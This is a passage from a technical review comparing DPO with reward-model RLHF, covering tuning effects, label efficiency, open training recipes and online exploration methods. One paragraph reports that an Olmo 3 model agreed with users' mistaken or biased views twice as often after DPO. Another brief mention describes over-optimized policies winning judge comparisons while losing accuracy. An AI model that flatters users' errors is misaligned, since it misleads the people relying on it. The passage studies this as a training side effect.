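The reward-based method did better in three of the four cases, and DPO did better in the fourth, Qwen after fine-tuning. DPO's win rate with Qwen was 35 points higher when training started from the fine-tuned model, so a comparison from a single starting point could have ranked either method first. The paper cautions that these are not head-to-head results, since each trained model was compared only with the original model.

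PPO and DPO can be trained on the same dataset and still learn from different labels. *TaP* (2025), which compares the two methods on several preference datasets, splits each dataset in half. One half trains the reward model, and the other supplies PPO's prompts and DPO's pairs. Both methods learn from the same number of labels, but from different pairs, and PPO uses twice as many prompts as DPO when the reward model's prompts are included.

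### What equal tuning does to rankings among direct methods

Researchers claim that many variants of DPO outperform it. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, 2025) compared eight direct methods using the same preference pairs, fine-tuned starting models and search over settings. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method. They did not include RLHF.

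Four of the methods are pairwise, meaning that the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. These are DPO, IPO, SimPO and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which scores a response by its odds, π(y) / (1 − π(y)), without a reference policy. The other four are pointwise, meaning that they raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected response's score separately.

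The table shows GPT-4 win rates for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Reddit summaries and Arena Hard win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback. The Arena Hard figures have a margin of error of about two points.

| Method | Type | Summaries (%) | Arena Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | | 35.6 | 2.6 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 |
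| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 |

On summaries, seven of the eight methods scored within 2.4 points of one another. On Arena Hard, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. If the type of method made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 70, because there are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. The same division appeared with Mistral 7B, but it was not clear with the 3-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback.

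Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods waste some of the model's capacity. Suppose the preferred response to a prompt has a score of 5 and the rejected one has 3. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap of 2. A pointwise loss keeps pushing the 3 down towards negative values, although the order is already right, which leaves less capacity for pairs the model still gets wrong. If the task is very easy, the model has enough capacity to push such scores down and still correct the wrongly ordered pairs. If it is very hard, the model can't do much of either.

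Among the pairwise methods, the results mostly failed to reproduce the published rankings. With good settings, DPO and IPO were almost equal, so IPO's squared loss brought no visible gain in peak quality. Its advantage in other experiments was that it tolerated longer training. The 2026 review recommends SimPO as the default choice because it "consistently outperforms DPO", but SimPO's lead here is close to the margin of error. In the Tülu 3 tests on UltraFeedback, both SimPO runs scored below the starting model.

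Tuning the hyperparameters affected results more than most differences between the losses did. Tuning β raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43 points and ORPO's by 7. If β had been left at 1, ASFT would have looked like a failure. Comparisons of DPO with RLHF call for the same caution when one method was tuned more than the other.

### How many pairs each method needs

None of these studies trains both methods on datasets of several sizes. Some vary the number of pairs for one method, and their results suggest that this number is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from a dataset.

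*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a reward model to select prompts for which preferences between responses vary most. DPO trained on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts reached 37.0% on AlpacaEval 2, while training on all the pairs peaked at 36.5%. The half-point difference means little, but using a tenth of the labels with no loss in quality is a large saving. The saving is smaller if the reward model needed labels of its own.

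*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) ranks pairs by the gap between DPO's implicit rewards for the two responses. The selected subsets often matched the full dataset for training both reward models and DPO policies, so redundant pairs affect RLHF as well as DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) combined selected parts of existing datasets into a smaller mixture, and DPO did better with it than with larger individual datasets.

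Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the number of examples used for supervised fine-tuning before preference training. With 5% to 10% of about 208,000 examples, all eight methods reached at least 95% of the score they got with the full set, a saving in demonstrations rather than preference labels. With fewer examples than that, DPO and IPO generally did best.

Repeated runs are also scarce. Yun and colleagues ran their summarization experiments with three seeds per method, which shows how much results vary with settings that already work. Most complaints about stability are about how often PPO or DPO fails when a developer moves to a new model or dataset, and these runs didn't test that.

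### What developers choose

Open training recipes often use DPO, usually alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks whether an answer is correct or follows an exact instruction, and the result replaces the reward model's score. RLVR needs no preference labels, so its success is not evidence for RLHF, which learns from human choices.

Tülu 3 used DPO for preference tuning and reserved PPO for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because experiments with a reward model and PPO take more compute and it is hard to tell in advance which reward model will produce a good policy. Adding reward-model scores to the verifiable rewards made the results noisier. RLVR reached the same rewards from a supervised model as from a DPO model, but the supervised model drifted further from its starting point.

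*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later open model family that was also trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. The table shows scores for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after each stage. The last column is for a version that continued RLVR for about three times as many steps.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR | Longer RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
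| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO improved mathematics, coding and chat but slightly weakened the model's ability to follow exact instructions. RLVR then raised that ability above its level before DPO, but the longer run eliminated all of DPO's gain in chat. The researchers keep the DPO stage because RLVR brought larger improvements after DPO than directly after fine-tuning. That comparison supports having a DPO stage, but it doesn't test whether RLHF would have done better at that stage.

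Labels are not scarce in this kind of recipe. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the DPO data for an Olmo 3 model as 125,000 pairs from a method called delta learning, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. Delta learning takes the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a Qwen model about a fiftieth of the size, without anyone comparing the two. A developer who can produce pairs this easily has little reason to choose a method because it uses each label more efficiently.

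Inexpensive preference pairs have drawbacks. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed with users' mistaken or biased views more than twice as often after DPO as before, and RLVR did not reverse the increase. The model agreed less often when trained only on the pairs judged by GPT than when trained only on the delta-learning pairs, so the choice of pairs explains at least part of the increase.

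Lambert, who worked on both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, thinks DPO suits recipes like Olmo's, which combine training data from many teacher models, and may help less in cleaner ones. Lambert also thinks most large laboratories have the engineering resources to use other methods. Recent open recipes also depart from basic DPO. Nemotron 3 combines it with a second loss on responses scored by a reward model, and LFM2 applies it to partly fresh responses, followed by a final RLVR stage.

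The choice between DPO and RLHF now affects the final result less than it did in 2023. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes a change from a single sequence of training stages to training many specialist models separately and then merging them. To merge them, developers have one student model generate responses and learn from the probabilities the specialists assign to those responses. MiMo-V2-Flash introduced this approach, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra also use it. Developers still train the specialists with older recipes, and at that stage they have to choose how to learn from preference pairs.

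## Results when new responses are labelled during training

Both RLHF and DPO have online versions, which collect labels on new responses as the policy changes. Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but trains on the same kind of responses as RLHF, so comparing the two helps show whether RLHF's lead comes from its objective or from fresh data.

Swamy and colleagues point out that labels from a model fitted to the original pairs add no information about people's preferences, whereas labels from a person or a stronger model can. *RLHF Workflow*, a 2024 recipe for online training, uses a preference model built from public datasets because open-source developers usually can't get human feedback during training.

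### The same loss on stored and new responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained policies online and offline with the same squared loss, IPO. In place of human raters, an 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled four public datasets and judged the final policies. The offline policies were trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online runs, a 770-million-parameter preference model, the same size as the policy, was trained on those pairs and then labelled new responses, so online training used no extra labels from the larger model.

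At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, online training generally won more comparisons than offline training, and its best results were higher on all four datasets. Poor offline tuning probably doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one group of settings for online training.

They then tested whether the online policies did better because they saw more varied responses. They saved every labelled pair from an online run and used the pairs for offline training. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run. Training on them in random order improved little over using the original dataset, except on the Chatbot Arena data. Light shuffling did no harm. The shuffled pairs had the same responses and labels as the online run, so the responses and labels alone can't explain the gain on the other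 datasets. The policy apparently has to see each response at about the stage of training when it would produce it.

Training offline on better responses did not help much either. The researchers sampled pairs of responses from the final online policy, which was much stronger than the starting policy, and had the 11-billion-parameter model label them. Training the starting policy offline on these pairs improved it only slightly. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy.

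The online policies ranked fewer than half of the stored pairs correctly but wrote better responses than the offline policies, which ranked 60% to 70% correctly. The gap in response quality narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters.

In another test, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with simple imitation of the preferred response. Online training still did better on most datasets, but the shuffled online pairs now worked about as well as the online run. The order of the data may therefore matter most for losses that push two responses apart, as IPO and DPO do.

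These experiments show that online training can have a large advantage without RLHF's reinforcement learning objective. A separate preference model labelled the new responses, so the experiments don't show that a reward model is unnecessary.

### Online DPO with a language model as judge

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), Guo, Zhang and colleagues removed the separate reward model. At each step, the policy generates two responses to a prompt, a language model chooses the better one, and the policy trains on the pair with the DPO loss. They used the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy and the largest version to choose between the responses.

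On Reddit summaries, people preferred online DPO to offline DPO in 64% of comparisons and offline DPO in 8%, with the rest tied. The figures were 59% and 20% for helpfulness, and 60% and 4% for harmlessness. Online versions of IPO and SLiC beat their offline versions by similar or larger margins. Offline DPO's win rate fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving. When people compared summaries from four methods at once, they chose online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and reinforcement learning from AI feedback 3%.

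However, the large judge gave online DPO information that offline DPO and RLHF lacked, because those two methods learned from human labels collected before training. Guo and colleagues repeated the summarization experiment with smaller judges and had Gemini Pro compare the results.

| Judge for online DPO | Win rate against offline DPO (%) | Win rate against RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS, same size as the policy | 35.8 | 50.4 |
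| PaLM 2-S | 46.7 | 63.9 |
| PaLM 2-L | 82.1 | 87.5 |

When the judge was the same size as the policy, online DPO performed worse than offline DPO and as well as RLHF, so new responses did not make up for a weak judge.

A more direct test of the objective used the same reward model for online DPO and reinforcement learning. Online DPO outperformed reinforcement learning, although it did much worse than online DPO with the large judge. But in the REBEL experiments on the same task, iterative DPO still did worse than PPO when both used the same reward model. So neither objective has a consistent advantage when both methods train on fresh responses labelled by the same source.

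Online DPO also needs many labels, because each pair needs its own. Guo and colleagues saw a change in behaviour after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples. A language model can supply enough labels for this, but they note that an individual user could not.

A judge can also give more information by scoring each response instead of choosing between responses. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, used a language model's scores to weight ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The scores agreed with people more often than the model's choices did, and the method beat both online DPO-style training and online RLHF.

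### How each round improves the data for the next

Suppose the best policy would give a certain answer 67% of the time, but the starting policy gives it only 2% of the time. A batch of 500 response pairs then contains about 20 examples of that answer. If training on the batch raises the policy's probability to 20%, the next batch contains about 200 examples, so the learner can estimate the answer's value more accurately. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, call this the coverage improvement principle.

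The analysis covers policies whose log-probabilities depend on a weighted sum of features. Let ε be the permitted error in the weights, R the limit on the weights' size, and C a measure of how poorly the starting policy's responses cover those of the target. The numbers of labels needed, given below, omit constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of features.

| Training | Labels needed |
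|---|---|
| Offline, from the starting policy's responses | At least C / ε² |
| Online DPO | About log(R/ε) batches, each the larger of C and R² / ε² |

With invented values of C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, offline training needs about 100,000 labels. Online DPO needs about four batches of 2,500, or 10,000 labels. Poor coverage multiplies the total number of labels needed for offline training, but it affects online training only in the early rounds.

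The offline figure is a lower bound for any method that learns only from comparisons of the starting policy's responses. It therefore applies to two-stage RLHF as well as DPO, even though RLHF scores new responses. In this theory, RLHF and DPO both benefit from fresh labels.

Online DPO has this guarantee only if each batch is large enough to bring the policy closer to the target. The judge must also follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the policy must be able to express the target. If the policy cannot, online DPO may never reach the best available policy, as in Shi and colleagues' examples. The theory also suggests collecting more labels in the first round, when coverage is poor, and in the last, when the remaining errors are small.

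Kim and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a public reward model as the judge. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the starting model scored 32.0%.

| Method | Offline (%) | Online, round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 |

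The offline DPO and distillation runs made three passes over the data, and the REBEL run made five. After three online rounds, DPO scored slightly higher than the two methods that use the size of the reward difference. But online training raised DPO's score by only four points, and online DPO needed two rounds to beat the offline run.

### Four algorithms on simulated choices

The largest reported saving in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The labels came from a reward model instead of people. This reward model was built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses, then chose one at random, using the Bradley-Terry probability given by the scores.

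The 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics, science and other subjects. The researchers processed them in batches of 64 and collected one choice per prompt. They used another 1,000 prompts to select settings and 1,000 more for the final evaluation, in which the simulator compared each policy with the original Gemma model.

All four algorithms use a reward model and train the policy on its scores. They differ in when they collect labels and which responses they compare.

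| Algorithm | Responses that receive labels | When the models change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Samples from the starting policy | After all the labels have arrived |
| Periodic RLHF | Samples from the latest policy | Retrained from the start after every 400 batches |
| Online RLHF | Two random samples from the current policy | After every batch |
| Information-directed exploration | The two samples whose comparison is most uncertain | After every batch |

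The offline version already trains its policy on new responses, and the researchers chose its best checkpoint by win rate on the 1,000 selection prompts. It is therefore close to ordinary two-stage RLHF, and the comparison shows how much new labels add beyond training on new responses.

### The update rule and the affirmative nudge

For a response y and an alternative y′, let p be the reward model's estimate of the probability that y would win. The online algorithms change the policy in the direction

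(p − ½ + ε) · ∇ log π(y) − β · ∇ KL(π_anchor ‖ π)

The KL term compares the two models' next-token predictions at each position in y and sums the results. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders. Without ε, a pair with p = 0.8 gives the better response a weight of 0.3 and the worse one −0.3. Like DPO's gradient, these weights push the two responses' probabilities apart without directly controlling their total.

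The affirmative nudge is a small positive number, ε. If ε were 0.05, for example, the weights would become 0.35 and −0.25. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online RLHF algorithms collapsed after a certain number of batches. Adding the nudge prevented the collapse at the original learning rate and gave better results than stopping before the collapse or lowering the learning rate.

The algorithm chooses each token from only the five most probable, so the nudge raises the probability of text that the policy was already likely to produce. This may keep probability from moving to unlikely tokens when training makes the worse response less likely. If the responses were ordinary samples from the policy, the nudge would average to zero, because raising one probability must lower others.

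The KL term also differs from RLHF's usual penalty. It is a forward KL rather than a reverse KL, and its reference is a moving average of the policy's past parameters rather than the fixed starting model. Like the moving reference in Xu and colleagues' PPO runs, this average slows changes in the policy without limiting its total distance from the original model.

Kim and colleagues describe REBEL as an extreme case of a moving reference, because it measures each round's changes from the previous round's policy. If every round reaches its exact optimum, each one reweights the policy by exp(r/β) again. In the first three-response example with β = 1, C's probability would be 0.53 after one round, 0.80 after two and 0.93 after three. In their experiment, REBEL's AlpacaEval score peaked in the third round and fell by about a point over the next two. The DeepMind anchor follows the policy more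 gradually, but the study isn't evidence for the standard KL penalty.

### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

The online algorithms sample 16 responses to each prompt, which form 120 possible pairs. In online RLHF, the simulator labels one random pair. Information-directed exploration instead looks for the pair whose label would be most informative for the reward model.

To estimate this, the researchers added 100 small networks to the reward model, increasing its size by less than 5%. Each network adds a different correction to the reward, with one part fixed at random and another trained on the labels. The corrections tend to be similar for familiar kinds of responses, because all the networks were trained on the same labels, and to differ for unfamiliar ones.

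The algorithm computes each network's predicted probability for every pair and selects the pair with the highest variance. If all 100 networks predict 50% for a pair, the variance is zero and the label would be mostly random. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label would help show which networks are right. A single reward model would predict 50% in both cases, so its prediction could not be used to distinguish them.

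In one example from the study, the prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

### A tenfold result and a thousandfold extrapolation

Information-directed exploration matched the win rate of offline RLHF with fewer than 20,000 preference labels, compared with 200,000 for offline RLHF. Online RLHF without the uncertainty model also did much better than offline RLHF, so only part of the reduction in labels came from selecting informative pairs.

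The claim of a 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each algorithm's win rate w after n choices to the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n / a)^(−b)

where a and b are constants. The fitted curves predict that exploration with a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion. That is 5,000 times the largest dataset in the experiment. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline RLHF. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. Small errors in the fitted exponents therefore change the prediction a great deal.

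Even the tenfold result depends on a simulated judge. The simulator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, which the reward model also assumes, but real annotators' choices may not. The same simulator also supplies the labels and measures the win rate. With real annotators, collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 would mean waiting for new labels more than 300 times during training. Periodic RLHF would need new labels only once every 25,600 choices, but it performed worse than information-directed exploration.

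The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh labels either. The online algorithms include the affirmative nudge, which the offline version lacks. For each batch of 64 prompts with labels, they also sample responses to 64 prompts without labels and use the reward model to pair high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones for training.

The study also tested online algorithms without a reward model, which is its most direct evidence about DPO-style training. The best of these did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with online RLHF. This result covers only the versions that the researchers tried, and the study has no offline DPO baseline. Scarce labels would explain the result, because a reward model can apply what it learns from one label to thousands of later responses, while a direct method trains only on labelled pairs. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the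 language model could label every new pair, so online DPO had less need for a reward model.

### Direct methods that choose their own pairs

Online DPO can also explore. Exploratory preference optimization (XPO) adds a bonus to the DPO objective that encourages the policy to try responses it knows little about. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose DEPO, which calculates a bonus from past comparisons. It represents each pair by a list of features, ψ, taken from the reference model's internal activations. The bonus is proportional to

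√( ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ )

where V records how often past pairs have varied along each feature. Suppose there are two features, with entries in V of 101 and 5. A new pair that differs only in the second, less familiar feature gets a bonus about 4.5 times as large as a pair that differs equally in the first.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds with a preference model as the judge. They also tested POPO, another method with an exploration bonus. The first two result columns show win rates on prompts similar to those in training.

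| Method | After round 2 (%) | After round 3 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 after round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 66.6 | 72.5 | 36.1 |
| XPO | 67.3 | 72.9 | 38.2 |
| POPO | 68.2 | 73.2 | 40.1 |
| DEPO | 68.9 | 74.1 | 41.6 |

DEPO gained more than five points over online DPO on AlpacaEval, but less than two on the other prompts. These results measure quality after the same number of rounds, not labels saved. On the prompts similar to training, DEPO after two rounds scored well below online DPO after three. If the rounds were equal in size, its bonus saved less than a third of the labels needed to match online DPO. Asghari and colleagues put the gains from earlier exploration methods at two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts than they used themselves.

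DEPO also improved code generation, where the preferences came from running the programs on test cases. The model trained with DEPO solved 18.8% of medium-difficulty problems, compared with 14.5% for online DPO and 15.2% for XPO.

Other selection rules have not reliably outperformed random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active preference learning in online DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The method selects the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then chooses the response pairs with the largest gaps in implicit reward. Across tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, it did not consistently improve win rates over randomly chosen pairs.

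That result doesn't contradict the DeepMind study, because the two methods select different pairs. A large gap in implicit reward means the policy strongly favours one response, whereas the DeepMind algorithm selects pairs on which many predictions disagree. If the policy is already right about a pair with a large gap, the label adds little.

Active selection sometimes improved stability. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with one of the judges, average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with random pairs but barely changed with selected pairs. Some, but not all, of the runs with random pairs collapsed. The benefit was much smaller for the stronger Llama and Qwen models.

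Their experiments also show that labelling new responses during training doesn't prevent over-optimization. With a weak judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by over ten points.

### Savings in computing

Active preference learning took about 20 times as long per training cycle as random selection, so even a modest reduction in labels could add a lot of training time. Other methods reduce computing instead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe one such method, DOTA, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026). DOTA tries to identify useful prompts before generating any responses. It uses the ratio of the policy's probabilities for two responses to estimate how much the pair would change the policy. This approximates the size of the gradient without running the reference model. DOTA cut computing by a factor of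 three on three Llama and Qwen models without reducing the quality of training.

*OPTune* (2024) saves time by generating new responses only for prompts whose current responses have the lowest rewards. In both methods, a reward model judges the responses, so skipping a prompt doesn't save a human label. The DeepMind algorithm uses extra computation to save labels. For every 64 choices, it generates 2,048 responses and updates both the reward model and the policy.
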